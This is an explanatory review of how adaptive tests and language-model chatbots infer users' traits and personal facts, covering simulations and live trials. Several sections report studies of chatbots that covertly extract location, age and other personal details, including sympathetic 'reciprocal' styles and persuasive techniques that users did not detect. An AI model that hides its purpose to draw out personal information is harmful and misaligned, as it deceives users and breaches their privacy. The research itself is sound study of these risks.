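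These figures come from a simulation that used the real answers of 308 people who had answered every item. For each person, the program picked items and looked up the answers. Because the short test reused answers from the full test, anything that distorted those answers affected both scores. The 308 people had also helped to calibrate the items.

Correlations with other depression questionnaires were lower, from 0.75 to 0.84. If we convert the correlations to bits, a dozen answers provide about 1.7 bits about the full-bank score but only 0.6 to 0.9 about the score on another questionnaire, partly because that questionnaire has errors of its own. *Development of computer adaptive tests to assess the psychological status of individuals* reports a wider gap. Its simulated test of depression over the past week used an average of 8 out of 57 items. The estimates correlated at 0.97 with scores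 from the full set but at only 0.69 with an established hospital questionnaire.

Gibbons and colleagues also gave the adaptive test to live participants and compared the results with clinicians' diagnoses. At one cut-off, it flagged 92% of people with major depression and 12% of healthy volunteers. But it flagged 36% of people who had received treatment in the past two years and no longer met the criteria for depression. When half the people tested have major depression, the test result provides 0.53 bits of information about the diagnosis if the other half are healthy volunteers, and 0.27 bits if they are from the recently treated group.

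Personality takes about as many questions per trait. In *Calibrating a new item pool to adaptively assess the Big Five*, Nieto, Abad and colleagues (2017) divided each of the five broad traits in the most widely used model of personality into six narrower ones, such as anxiety and self-discipline. They gave 826 psychology students in Spain a pool of questions, 360 of which they kept, and then simulated adaptive tests from the answers. With four questions for each narrow trait, or 120 in all, the scores correlated at 0.95 on average with those from all 360.

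The reliability of these four-item scores averaged about 0.81, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9 with the true score, or 1.2 bits per trait. At four questions per trait, the 12-bit description of ten unrelated traits would take 40 questions. The formula for ideal yes-or-no items gives 43. At the depression test's pace of about 11 seconds per question, 40 questions would take seven or eight minutes.

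### How much adapting helps

Some of the savings come from using good questions, which would help even if everyone got the same ones. Lin, Brown and Williams tested this in a live experiment in *Multidimensional Forced-Choice CAT with Dominance Items*. They recruited 1,440 people from a website for practising job assessments and analysed responses from 1,150 of them. For each of 120 pairs of adjectives, participants chose the one that described them better. Some participants got pairs chosen adaptively, and others got a fixed set the researchers had optimised for the average person.

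The adaptive tests were only very slightly more precise, and at shorter lengths they had no notable advantage. Lin and colleagues point out that most earlier studies had compared adaptive tests with randomly chosen items, which are easier to outperform. Their own item bank also left little room for adapting, because each test used 240 of its 279 adjectives, and most of these distinguished only weakly between people with different levels of a trait. Early in the test, the estimates were probably too unreliable to guide the choice of items. Adapting helped most for people far from the average, whom the fixed set suited least.

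Adapting made more difference in *A Computerized Adaptive Test for the Knowledge of Effective Parenting Test–Internalizing Module*, where 6 or 7 adaptive items were as precise as a fixed short form of 10. In *Interpretable machine learning for hikikomori screening*, a test for severe social withdrawal used an average of 7 of its 15 items on a separate group of about 2,900 people. The test uses a decision tree, a branching plan of questions fitted in advance to other people's answers, instead of a logistic model.

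Adaptive tests can also run out of suitable questions. In the data from Luijten and colleagues, young people who reported no symptoms answered the maximum of 12 questions, because the items were written to distinguish levels of illness and could not measure good health precisely. The depression test by Gibbons and colleagues stopped early for lack of informative items in 15% of cases, nearly all involving people with too few symptoms to measure precisely.

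### What carries over to conversation

The square-root law comes from the way people answer, so it would also apply to even a very capable chatbot that asked similar questions. But a chatbot might start with a better prior. Gibbons and colleagues suggest starting a repeat test from the patient's previous score, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations could do something similar.

The system could also use what it knows about one trait to estimate another. In *Psychometric evaluation of separate anxiety and depression item banks*, people's anxiety and depression scores correlated at 0.78. If the scores are roughly normal, knowing one gives about 0.68 bits of information about the other before the system asks about it.

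Calibration is harder to reproduce in conversation. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) used adaptive tests as a baseline for a language-model method, and calibrated them on more than 70,000 people's answers to a bank of 91 survey questions. Such a test needs new data before it can use a new question. A chatbot may word every question differently, and the user's reply may not fit any fixed set of options.

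A system might instead infer what an item measures from its wording. *When Can Text Embeddings Replace Item Calibration* (Mehrabi, 2026) tested this for the Big Five by simulating 200 people who each answered 20 adaptively chosen items. With calibrated items, the estimated traits correlated at 0.857 with the true ones. When a small language model inferred from the text which traits each item measured, the correlation was 0.825, compared with 0.802 for calibrated items chosen at random. The simulation still used real data for the average strength of the items, so the text replaced only part of the calibration.

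However, the uncertainty calculated by the text-based version was nearly four times that of the calibrated one, although its estimates were only slightly worse. Personality items use such similar language that the model represented the five traits as nearly the same. A test that stopped at a fixed level of precision would have asked far too many questions. A chatbot with this problem would keep asking about things it could already estimate fairly well.

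Language models can also write new items. In *Development of a Computerized Adaptive Item Bank for the Big Five Personality* (2026), Gao and colleagues used three models to write personality items in Chinese. Two rounds of empirical testing showed that the results were good, but a chatbot inventing a question mid-conversation would have to use it without such testing.

Test takers also have reasons to cooperate. Gibbons and colleagues paid their participants, the students in Spain got course credit, and the job applicants received a personal feedback report. Researchers can also exclude people who give careless, invalid or unusual answers, as Nieto and colleagues did with 45 of their 871 original participants. A chatbot has to work with whatever its users type, and someone asking for help with a train ticket may not want to answer a dozen questions about their mood.

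Most adaptive tests assume that the trait they were designed to measure is the only thing connecting the answers. In a depression test, two questions about poor sleep break this assumption, because a person with a noisy neighbour may answer yes to both without being depressed. Gibbons and colleagues therefore added separate factors for areas such as mood and physical symptoms. They warn that a model with only one trait can understate the uncertainty in its estimates. Follow-up questions in a conversation are likely to overlap in the same way, since they usually stay on one topic.

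The trait may also change. *Initial Development of a Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Test for Intensive Longitudinal Assessment* (McClure, Ammerman and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for suicide risk, which has several dimensions and can rise or fall within hours. Even a precise estimate from the morning may therefore be a poor guide to the person's state that evening.

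## Simulations: language models that choose their own questions

An adaptive test can use only questions that researchers have already tried out on many people. A language model has been trained on so much writing by and about people that it can estimate how different users would answer a new question, and therefore how much the answer would reveal. Three recent methods use this ability. Their developers tested them without live participants, either by looking up answers people had already given or by having another language model play the user.

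### How the methods choose a question

In all three methods, the system considers a set of questions, predicts the possible answers to each, and asks the question with the largest expected information gain. The methods differ in how the system represents the user.

Wang, Zollo and colleagues represent a user only by the answers she has given so far. They took Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on records of other people's answers. Each record strung together one person's questions and answers in random order, and the model learned to predict each answer from those before it. For a new user, the system chooses a question in four steps:

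1. It estimates the probability of each possible answer to a candidate question, given the answers so far.
2. It adds each possible answer to the record in turn, as if the user had given it, and predicts the target answers again.
3. It averages the entropy left in the target answers, giving more weight to the more likely replies.
4. After doing this for every candidate, it asks the question with the lowest average and adds the user's real answer to the record.

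This is greedy selection. The researchers also tested a version that plans ahead. It takes the most promising questions, simulates several continuations of the conversation after each, and asks the question whose continuations bring the most information on average.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, have the model write down explicit guesses about the target. Their method needs no extra training. In a game of Twenty Questions about celebrities, each round goes as follows:

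1. The model lists about 15 people who fit the answers so far, with instructions to make the list varied.
2. It checks each name against every earlier answer, and drops the name if that answer would have had a probability below 0.2 for that person. The remaining names all get equal weight.
3. It suggests 15 questions that would split the list roughly in half.
4. For every question and every name, it estimates the probability of a yes. The system uses these probabilities to calculate each question's expected information gain.
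5. The system asks the question with the largest gain. Names that fit the new answer stay on the list for the next round.

The first two steps guard against two weaknesses of language models, which often settle on a few candidates too early and suggest people who conflict with earlier answers. In one check, the researchers told the model only that a famous person had contributed to the arts and not to science, then asked it 200 times for a random person who fitted. It gave only six names, and Vincent van Gogh came up 93 times. Those frequencies have an entropy of 2 bits, about the same as a random choice among four equally likely artists.

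Wang, Wu and Zeevi used a fixed set of 2,058 personas, each a profile of a real American who had answered more than 500 questions for an earlier research project. They took 91 questions, each with four possible answers, from a worldwide survey of values. For every persona and question, they had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimate the probability of each answer. The system then treats a new user as if she were one of the personas, though which one is unknown.

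The system gives each persona a weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights after every answer. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the persona would have given that answer, then divides by the total so that the weights again add up to 1. Suppose there are only three personas, and the user says she trusts the courts "not very much":

| Persona | Weight before | Probability of this answer | Product | Weight after |
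|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired teacher | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Nurse | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Lorry driver | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

To predict another answer, the system averages the personas' probabilities using these weights. If the teacher, nurse and driver have a 20%, 40% and 80% chance of distrusting the press, the predicted chance that the user distrusts it rises from 40% to 60%.

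To choose a question, the system computes this update for every possible answer to every remaining question. This takes little computation because GPT-5-mini has already supplied all the probabilities. On a laptop, ordering all the available questions took an average of about 0.14 seconds per person.

### How much better questions help

Choudhury and colleagues tested their method on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, from everyday objects to mythical creatures. The model asking the questions knew the category but had no list of possible targets. These are the shares of games that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, won within 20 questions:

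| Category | Model simply prompted to ask | Question that splits the list most evenly | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45% | 83% | 93% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 63% | 86% |
| Things | 34% | 40% | 64% |

GPT-4o lost more than half of the celebrity games because it chose poor questions and made poor use of the answers. It had enough questions, since twenty error-free answers could distinguish about a million celebrities. When the researchers left out the check against earlier answers, the system's success rate with celebrities fell from 86% to 52%. When they let GPT-4o pick the most informative question instead of calculating the gains, the rate was 50%. It was 64% when the system chose the question with the least predictable answer, the same mistake that would lead a system to ask users about their house numbers.

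All the models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions without help. Guessing a celebrity is also easier than identifying an ordinary user, because the model already has a lot of information about every candidate.

In another test, the system had five multiple-choice questions to learn a user's taste in films. The researchers took 200 real people's film ratings and had a language model turn each set into a paragraph about that person's taste. A model playing the user answered from this paragraph, then rated ten recommended films. The full method produced better recommendations than simple prompting, but the gains were smaller than in Twenty Questions. The gains were clearest when different kinds of model played the user and the questioner. Because a model rated the films, the test doesn't show whether the 200 people would have liked them.

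Wang, Zollo and colleagues tested their method on real answers from an American opinion survey and a maths tutoring service, and on a language model's answers to 1,200 questions about each of 800 objects. In each trial, the system chose questions from a set of 20 and predicted the answers to five others. After four questions, it predicted 59.9% of the survey answers correctly, compared with 40.9% for the original Llama model, which had no extra training and got random questions. Much of that difference may come from the training, since the comparison changed both the model and the way of choosing questions.

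A separate comparison used the trained model throughout and changed only how it chose questions. Greedy selection beat random choice in all three settings, and planning ahead did better still. The benefit was greatest for rare answers, those that fewer than 30% of the population would give. In the opinion survey, the relative gain in accuracy was five times as large for rare answers as for all answers. For the maths students and the objects, it was more than ten times as large.

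Common answers are easy to guess from population data, so a system gains less by questioning the individual about them. Accuracy on rare answers probably also started lower, which would make the same improvement look larger in relative terms. Still, a rare answer reveals more about a person, at least 1.7 bits if fewer than 30% of people give it.

Choosing questions by their calculated gains can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers used the untrained Llama model to choose questions about the objects, its accuracy on rare answers was almost 15% lower than with random questions. The calculation relies on the model's own predictions, so a model that predicts answers badly also misjudges which questions would help.

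### Small gains with real respondents

The persona study shows most clearly what each extra answer adds. Wang, Wu and Zeevi set the starting weights using about 70,000 people's survey answers, then tested the system on another 17,692 respondents. They randomly picked five target questions, the same for everyone, and let the system ask any of the other 86.

They scored the predictions by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the system gave to the person's real answer, averaged over people and targets. Lower is better, and dividing by 0.693 converts the loss to bits.

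| Questions asked | Greedy selection | Fixed list | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.019 | 1.039 | 1.033 |
| 10 | 1.006 | 1.020 | 1.022 |
| 15 | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.015 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.010 |
| 30 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 1.005 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 86 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Greedy selection did about as well with 10 questions as random choice did with 30. It also beat conventional adaptive tests, the best of which scored 1.044 after five questions and 1.015 after 20.

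But the total gain was tiny. Between the 5th question and the 86th, greedy selection's loss fell by 0.021, or 0.03 bits per target answer, and the probability it typically gave to the real answer rose from 36.1% to 36.9%. The best result in the table, from the fixed list of 20 questions, corresponds to 37.6%.

The first few questions may have helped more, but the published scores start at five questions, so they don't show how well the system could predict before it asked anything. Giving all four answers equal probability would score 1.386, or 2 bits. Knowledge of the population and the first five answers together therefore reduced the uncertainty by 0.53 bits per target, and most of that reduction could have come from knowledge of the population.

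A dozen answers to an adaptive depression test provide far more information, roughly 1.7 bits, about the patient's score. All the questions in the test are about depression, and combining many answers averages out their noise. In the persona study, the targets were single answers from a survey covering family, politics, religion and work, and many of the other questions probably had little to do with them. After all 86 questions, 1.44 bits of uncertainty remained in each target. Nobody knows how much of this a better system could remove, because the data don't include the second round of answers needed to estimate a retest ceiling.

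The system also needed little detail to make these predictions. When the researchers merged the 2,058 personas into 50 types, greedy selection's loss after 20 questions rose only from 0.984 to 0.990 in a sample of 10,000 people. Specifying one of 50 types takes at most 5.6 bits.

### When more answers make predictions worse

Greedy selection was ahead of the fixed list after 5 and 10 questions but behind after 15. Wang, Wu and Zeevi attribute the reversal to a misspecified model, because real people don't match any of the personas exactly. As evidence, they simulated users whose answers came from the personas. With these users, greedy selection stayed ahead until both methods had asked every question, and more questions always helped.

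With real people, greedy selection can settle too early on the wrong personas. Suppose a woman distrusts the courts because of a bad divorce but otherwise thinks much like the retired teacher. Her answer about the courts makes the lorry driver seem the best match. The system then picks questions that distinguish between people like the driver, and may not ask the ones that would reveal its mistake. With a fixed list, her answer about the courts wouldn't change which topics the system covers next.

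The fixed list had to be well chosen, though. The researchers built it before seeing any of the person's answers, by repeatedly adding the question that their model predicted would help most. A fixed list of 20 random questions scored only 1.036.

The fixed list also got worse after 20 questions, which committing too early doesn't explain. A likely reason is that the system treats a persona's answers as independent of each other. Suppose it asks the woman about judges after asking about courts, and each persona has the same answer probabilities for both questions. Her second answer adds almost no information, but the system multiplies the weights again, which raises the driver's weight from 0.60 to 0.86 and the predicted chance that she distrusts the press from 60% to 73%.

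Overconfident personas make this much worse. In one variant, GPT-5-mini gave a single answer for each persona and question, and the system assumed that the persona would choose it 90% of the time. With greedy selection, the loss rose from 1.218 after five questions to 1.472 after all 86, which is worse than giving all four answers equal probability.

Training on real people's answers seems to protect against this. When Wang, Zollo and colleagues' trained model was 70% confident, it was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence stayed close to its accuracy after one, four and eight questions. They did not test it on conversations as long as 86 questions.

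The fixed list could also overtake greedy selection at a different point for other targets. The persona study used only one set of five targets, and its small margins of error reflect differences between respondents but not the choice of targets. A system might do best by asking its first ten questions adaptively and then switching to a fixed list, but the researchers did not try this.

### A chatbot with a hidden purpose

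Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, simulated a chatbot that, unlike the systems in these tests, had a reason to hide what it wanted to know. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, played a friendly conversation partner with secret instructions to find out the user's location, age and sex. Before each reply, it wrote hidden notes about what it had inferred and what to say next. Another copy of GPT-4 played the user, with an invented profile and instructions not to reveal these facts.

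The researchers ran 224 conversations using 20 profiles. The chatbot's best guess was right 60.3% of the time for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex, or 59.2% overall. If the three guesses were independent, all three would be right in about one in five conversations.

A coin toss would guess sex correctly half the time, so 67.9% accuracy provides little information, only 0.09 bits if the profiles were evenly split and errors were equally common for both sexes. A correct location can provide far more. The researchers did not report results for a chatbot that talked to the same users without steering the conversation, so we can't tell how much the steering helped.

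GPT-4 could also infer such facts from text that people had written without being questioned. Staab and colleagues gave it Reddit comments by 520 people, and it inferred eight kinds of personal attribute with 85.5% accuracy, measured against labels the researchers had assigned by reading the same profiles. In one illustration, a writer complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre.

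The steering chatbot relied on GPT-4 to choose what to say next, much like the simply prompted models in Twenty Questions. A chatbot that also calculated how much each question was expected to reveal might learn faster. However, the most informative question could look out of place in a friendly chat, so a system designed to avoid detection would have to give up some speed.

### Training a model to ask

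Developers could also train a model to ask good questions, so it would not need to calculate gains during the conversation. Choudhury and colleagues describe several attempts. Zhang and colleagues (2024) and Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward models whose questions led quickly to the right answer. Andukuri and colleagues (2024) trained a model on examples of its own successful questioning.

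Mazzaccara and colleagues (2024) trained models to prefer questions with unpredictable answers. This makes sense for objects, where most questions have clear answers. With people, it could teach a model to ask for details like house numbers, which are hard to predict but reveal little else about the person.

The essayist Gwern, in *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, proposes a way to train an interviewer specifically to learn about people. It remains a proposal, without an experiment. Gwern argues that simply telling a model to interview someone may not work well, because it might imitate a stereotypical psychoanalyst, and because its training data contain few examples of efficient interviews. The plan is to create such examples:

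1. Collect a large set of personality questions and answers in which each person has an identity number and has answered as many questions as possible.
2. Train a language model on these records, so that it can estimate which person gave a series of answers.
3. For each person, search for the order of questions that raises the probability of the correct identity number fastest.
4. Train the model on the resulting question-and-answer sequences, so that it learns to conduct similar interviews with new users.

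Gwern acknowledges that this model would probably keep to questions from its training data. To teach it to invent questions, Gwern proposes adding a stage with perhaps 10,000 simulated people, who can answer any question. The developers would collect a huge number of questions, for instance from internet text, have the simulated people answer them, and repeat the search and the training. If every question in the new interviews is different, the model can't succeed by memorising a list.

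One problem is that the search uses hindsight. Suppose one person in 1,000 has lived on a boat. The ideal interview for that person might start by asking about boats, because a yes provides about 10 bits. But for a new user, the expected gain from this question is about 0.01 bits, since almost everyone says no. A model trained on interviews like this could learn to keep asking questions that are unlikely to reveal much. The developers could avoid this by choosing questions with the highest average gain across everyone who might be answering.

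The proposal also trains the model to identify people, although its main purpose is to predict their answers. Gwern reasons that once the model has located someone among all possible personalities, it can predict her answers to any other question about personality. That may be true after a long interview, but in a short one, the questions that identify someone fastest may be about odd facts that predict little else. Scoring each question by how much it improves predictions of held-out answers, as Wang, Zollo and colleagues do, would suit the goal of prediction better.

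The simulated people in the second stage add a further risk because their answers come from the same model that the developers want to improve. If the model is wrong about how nurses think, the simulated nurses' answers will confirm the mistake, and the interviewer will learn to ask questions that work only on simulated nurses.

### What simulated users leave out

Real users can refuse to answer a question, which simulated users rarely do. Wang, Wu and Zeevi excluded survey respondents who had left more than a fifth of the questions blank, and they barred the system from asking any remaining respondent a question that person had skipped. Asking a live user a question she won't answer would use up a turn and might make her suspicious. A refusal can also be informative, since people who won't state their income may differ from those who will, but the system had no refusals to learn from.

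The simulations also don't include users who get tired or leave. To keep a user talking, a system has to weigh the information from each question against the chance that it will be the last one the user answers.

Lying is harder to assess. A language model playing a user normally answers from the profile it was given and has no reputation to protect. Real survey answers may include lies, but the tests count a prediction as correct if it matches the lie.

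The tests of the three methods also included no vague answers, because the answers came from fixed sets of options. Choudhury and colleagues restricted their system to multiple-choice questions because language models estimate probabilities better for a short list of options than for free text. A real user might reply "it depends" or answer a different question. The system would have to interpret the reply before updating its estimates, and each misinterpretation would have the same effect as a wrong answer.

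When one model plays both the user and the questioner, both roles rely on the same assumptions about people. Choudhury and colleagues therefore ran some tests with a different model in each role, and their method kept its advantage. But different language models learn from much of the same text, so they may still match each other better than they match real people.

Most of these omissions make questioning look faster than it would be with real users. Fixed options can also make it look slower, because people often volunteer more than they are asked for. A user who wants help with a letter to her landlord may mention her street, her job and her children in one message, before the assistant asks her anything.

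## Experiments: chatbots that question live participants

Several teams have had chatbots question live participants, who can refuse to answer, lie or lose patience. Some measured how accurately a chatbot could infer people's traits, and others counted the personal facts people revealed.

### Fifteen turns with GPT-4

An early trial gives the clearest measure of speed. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), 566 Americans each chatted with GPT-4 for 15 turns. They knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about. They then filled in a 60-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The median time was about 19 minutes, which probably includes the questionnaire.

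The researchers compared three versions of the chatbot. One had to assess the user's personality without revealing that aim, one had to get to know the user, and one was an ordinary assistant that asked no personal questions. GPT-4 then read each transcript and rated the user on every trait. The table shows how strongly these ratings correlated with users' own answers, and how many bits of information each correlation represents if scores are normally distributed.

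| The chatbot's task | Average correlation | Bits per trait | Bits for all five traits | Bits per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess personality | 0.443 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.053 |
| Get acquainted | 0.218 | 0.035 | 0.18 | 0.012 |
| Act as an ordinary assistant | 0.117 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

The version that assessed personality learned about 16 times as much as the ordinary assistant, but still very little. Its ratings narrowed the range of plausible scores on each trait by 10%. If it had used them to guess whether people were above or below average on a trait, it would have been right about 65% of the time, compared with 54% for the ordinary assistant.

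This chatbot learned less about all five traits in 15 turns than the one bit that a single yes-or-no answer can carry. At 0.053 bits per turn, it would need about 19 turns to learn one bit. Adaptive tests are much faster. The Spanish personality test gained 1.2 bits per trait from four questions, and at that pace 20 questions would provide 6 bits about five traits, or 0.3 bits per question.

The chatbot had a harder task than such a test because it had to keep the conversation natural and interpret whatever people typed, with only three turns per trait.

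The instructions to participants made little difference. Some were told to have a natural conversation, and others to use the chatbot as they normally would. The assessing version reached an average correlation of 0.438 in the first group and 0.448 in the second.

Results for single traits varied more. In the second group, the correlation was 0.640 for neuroticism but only 0.245 for agreeableness. Each combination of chatbot and instructions had fewer than 110 participants, so these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for neuroticism runs from 0.51 to 0.74, which corresponds to 0.21 to 0.58 bits.

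### What the conversion to bits assumes

People's answers to the questionnaire also contain errors. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.85, the chatbot would have learned about 0.19 bits per trait instead of 0.16. But if the five traits overlap, the total includes some information twice.

Using the average correlation slightly understates the total, because bits increase disproportionately as correlations rise. Converting each trait's correlation to bits and then adding them gives 0.88 bits instead of 0.79. The rate per turn is also an average, and some turns probably revealed much more than others.

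Errors that are the same for everyone don't affect a correlation. Across all versions of the chatbot, GPT-4's ratings were too low by an average of 0.4 points for openness and 1.6 for neuroticism, on a scale from 1 to 5. A system that used these ratings uncorrected would rate nearly all its users as calmer than they say they are. To correct this, it would need questionnaire answers from other users.

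The figures measure what GPT-4 inferred from the transcripts, which may have contained more information about the participants. Peters and colleagues used very simple instructions and regard their results as a lower bound.

Based on the same figures, a profile precise enough to reach a correlation of 0.9 would take about 260 turns, or five to six hours at the pace of this trial, if every turn were as informative as the first 15 and all errors were independent. In practice, it would probably take longer, because people can give the same misleading impression in every message.

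### Collecting facts

Chatbots can collect facts much faster than they can measure traits. If people's ages are spread evenly over 80 years, a truthful answer to "How old are you?" provides 6.3 bits towards identifying someone. That is eight times the information GPT-4 got about all five traits.

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how readily people give up personal details to a chatbot. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each of which paired one of three language models with one of four conversation styles. Chatbots with the ordinary style served as a baseline. Those with the direct style asked openly for personal details, those with the user-benefit style offered help before asking, and those with the reciprocal style also offered sympathy and reassurance. A program then counted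 the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories.

| Style | Personal details disclosed | Participants' view | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | Low risk, trusted | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | Risky, asked too much | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | Risky, asked too much | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct, far more than ordinary | Least risky of the three probing styles, trusted as much as ordinary | 4 |

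According to King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), the probing chatbots got people to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information than ordinary chatbots did. The ratio is so high partly because the ordinary chatbots rarely asked for personal details, so it mainly shows that people answer when a chatbot asks. The three probing styles asked about equally often, so asking less does not explain why the reciprocal chatbots got fewer details.

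People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They revealed their income and health problems less often, either because they were less willing to share them or because the chatbots asked about them less.

The largest of the three models, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, collected more than the two smaller ones. Its users were more likely to feel that it asked for too much, and some complained that it asked several questions at once. But its users didn't consider it riskier or trust it less. The smallest model, from the French company Mistral, often stopped asking personal questions after the first few turns and only answered the user.

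Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 other people a web form that asked for personal details in return for a more personalised chat. Only 12 of them (24%) disclosed anything, compared with 97.5% and 93% of participants in the two most successful chatbot groups. Participants in those two groups answered 84% and 88% of the chatbots' personal questions. Only three people filled in the whole form, and all three gave false information.

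This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of conversation. The form had a button to skip the details, but someone talking to a chatbot has to ignore or refuse a question. The 50 people were also recruited separately, so they may have differed from those in the main trial. Still, the chats produced much more detailed answers. The form's optional text box drew only three replies, one of them mentioning a liking for country music, whereas one participant who asked a chatbot for honeymoon advice described how the couple had met and a parent's objections to the match.

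### False answers as a defence

People who talked to the direct and user-benefit chatbots were more likely to report giving false or incomplete details. To test these reports, Zhan and colleagues compared what people had told the chatbots with their records at Prolific, the recruitment website. They sampled 70 people who said they had given false details and 70 who said they had not. They could check 41 people in the first group, and 40 of those had given false details. They could check 20 in the second group, and 17 of those had told the truth.

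Of the 40 confirmed cases, 33 involved the direct or user-benefit chatbots. We can't infer from this what share of each chatbot's users lied, because the researchers picked people who had admitted lying. The ordinary chatbots also asked for few details that users could have lied about. But only four of the confirmed cases involved the reciprocal chatbots, which asked for such details about as often as the direct and user-benefit ones.

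A lie can do more damage to a user model than a refusal. Suppose a system asks a yes-or-no question to which both answers are equally likely. If one user in five refuses to answer, regardless of their true answer, the system still gets 0.8 bits of information on average. If one in five lies and the system can't tell who, it gets only 0.28 bits. Some participants said that their names were made up, which would let a system treat those answers as refusals.

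Vague answers also reveal information about the user. One participant gave their age as between 21 and 25. If ages are spread evenly over 80 years, that five-year range provides 4 bits, compared with 6.3 for an exact age.

Lying works best when the system asks for more than it needs. A false day and month of birth would have been a good defence for the woman in 90210 who asked about medical check-ups. Anyone looking her up would have found nobody, or the wrong person, and she would have got the same advice. A false year, however, could have got her the wrong list of check-ups.

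People can use this defence only if they realise that a question is unnecessary. Users of the reciprocal chatbots reported giving false details as rarely as users of the ordinary ones. The reciprocal chatbots collected fewer details than the blunt ones, but a larger share of those details was probably true. The trial can't show which style collected more true information overall, because the researchers could check only a few demographic facts. Zhan and colleagues also warn that a language model may be able to infer the truth from partial or inaccurate details.

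### Whether participants noticed

In the trial by Peters and colleagues, participants rated their conversation on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the averages for the three versions of the chatbot:

| Statement | Assess personality | Get acquainted | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation was natural | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| The conversation was pleasant | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| The conversation was engaging | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
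| My partner asked good questions | 5.9 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| My partner gave good answers | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| My partner was humanlike | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Participants liked the chatbot that assessed them almost as much as the one that got acquainted with them, and more than an ordinary assistant, except that the assistant gave better answers. Peters and colleagues found no systematic pattern of significant differences between the assessing and getting-acquainted versions, but the assessing version scored slightly lower on every statement. Among participants told to have a natural conversation, the gap was fairly clear for asking good questions, where the assessing version scored 5.9 and the getting-acquainted version scored 6.3.

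The researchers did not ask whether participants had noticed the assessment. Some may have noticed and not minded, since many people enjoy talking about themselves.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, got similar ratings in a trial with 84 people in China. Each participant had nine conversations, averaging five or six turns, about studies, work or daily life. All the chatbots were designed to collect personal information without the user noticing, and some also used persuasive techniques. Conversations with these techniques produced the targeted kind of information 61.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% without them. The paper also gives the second figure as 32.7%, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

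The most successful version adapted its approach to the user and collected the targeted information 73.3% of the time. Participants rated it no worse for usability, trust or satisfaction than the version without persuasive techniques. When it was collecting personal information of any kind, they rated it higher on all three. One participant thought the questions were meant to help the chatbot solve the task, and another found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic.

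Zhang and colleagues conclude that users failed to detect the manipulation. Their evidence is mostly indirect, because it comes from ratings and comments. The trial also had no harmless chatbot for comparison, because every version collected information.

Zhan and colleagues compared their probing chatbots with ordinary ones and found that clumsy probing often made people uncomfortable. Participants expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbots and 19% of those with the user-benefit chatbots. One said it felt like an interrogation. No one reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbots, and participants found their questions as relevant and justified as the ordinary chatbots' questions. But a few found the sympathy fake, and one asked why an AI needed to know such things.

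Together, the three trials suggest that a skilful chatbot can probe people without making the conversation less pleasant, at least in a study. All three paid their participants. Peters and colleagues warned participants that their responses would be usable only if the exchange was real and meaningful, which may have encouraged openness. Zhan and colleagues excluded 30 people who had barely interacted with their chatbots, and some of those people may have been the most cautious. Many participants in the Chinese trial were young and had a technical education.

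People may also have trusted the chatbots because universities ran the studies. But many participants lied to Zhan's chatbots about details the researchers could already see in their Prolific records, which suggests they behaved much as they would outside a study.

All the models date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model might ask more relevant questions and make its probing harder to notice. But a more capable model isn't necessarily subtler, since Zhan's largest model collected more information and also seemed more demanding.

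### Newer models

Accuracy in inferring traits has not clearly risen since the 2024 trial. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, with 33 people. Each person had 20 conversations, four for each Big Five trait. Each conversation started with a prepared question, such as what the person had needed to get done that week, and allowed up to 10 user messages.

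The correlation between the model's scores and a standard questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. The average was about 0.456 (0.17 bits per trait), almost the same as GPT-4's 0.443. However, 33 people are too few to detect a moderate improvement. For a single trait, a correlation of 0.456 in a sample this size has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.69. Each user sent at least 20 messages and possibly as many as 200.

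Matšenas and colleagues describe the two methods as statistically equivalent for three of the traits, because the average scores did not differ significantly. This test doesn't show whether the methods agreed about individuals, since a chatbot that gave everyone the average score would also pass it.

Participants rated the chatbot's profiles and the questionnaire's as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. But the scores in the two profiles agreed only moderately, so some people must have accepted two noticeably different descriptions of themselves, which makes a user's approval weak evidence that a profile is correct.

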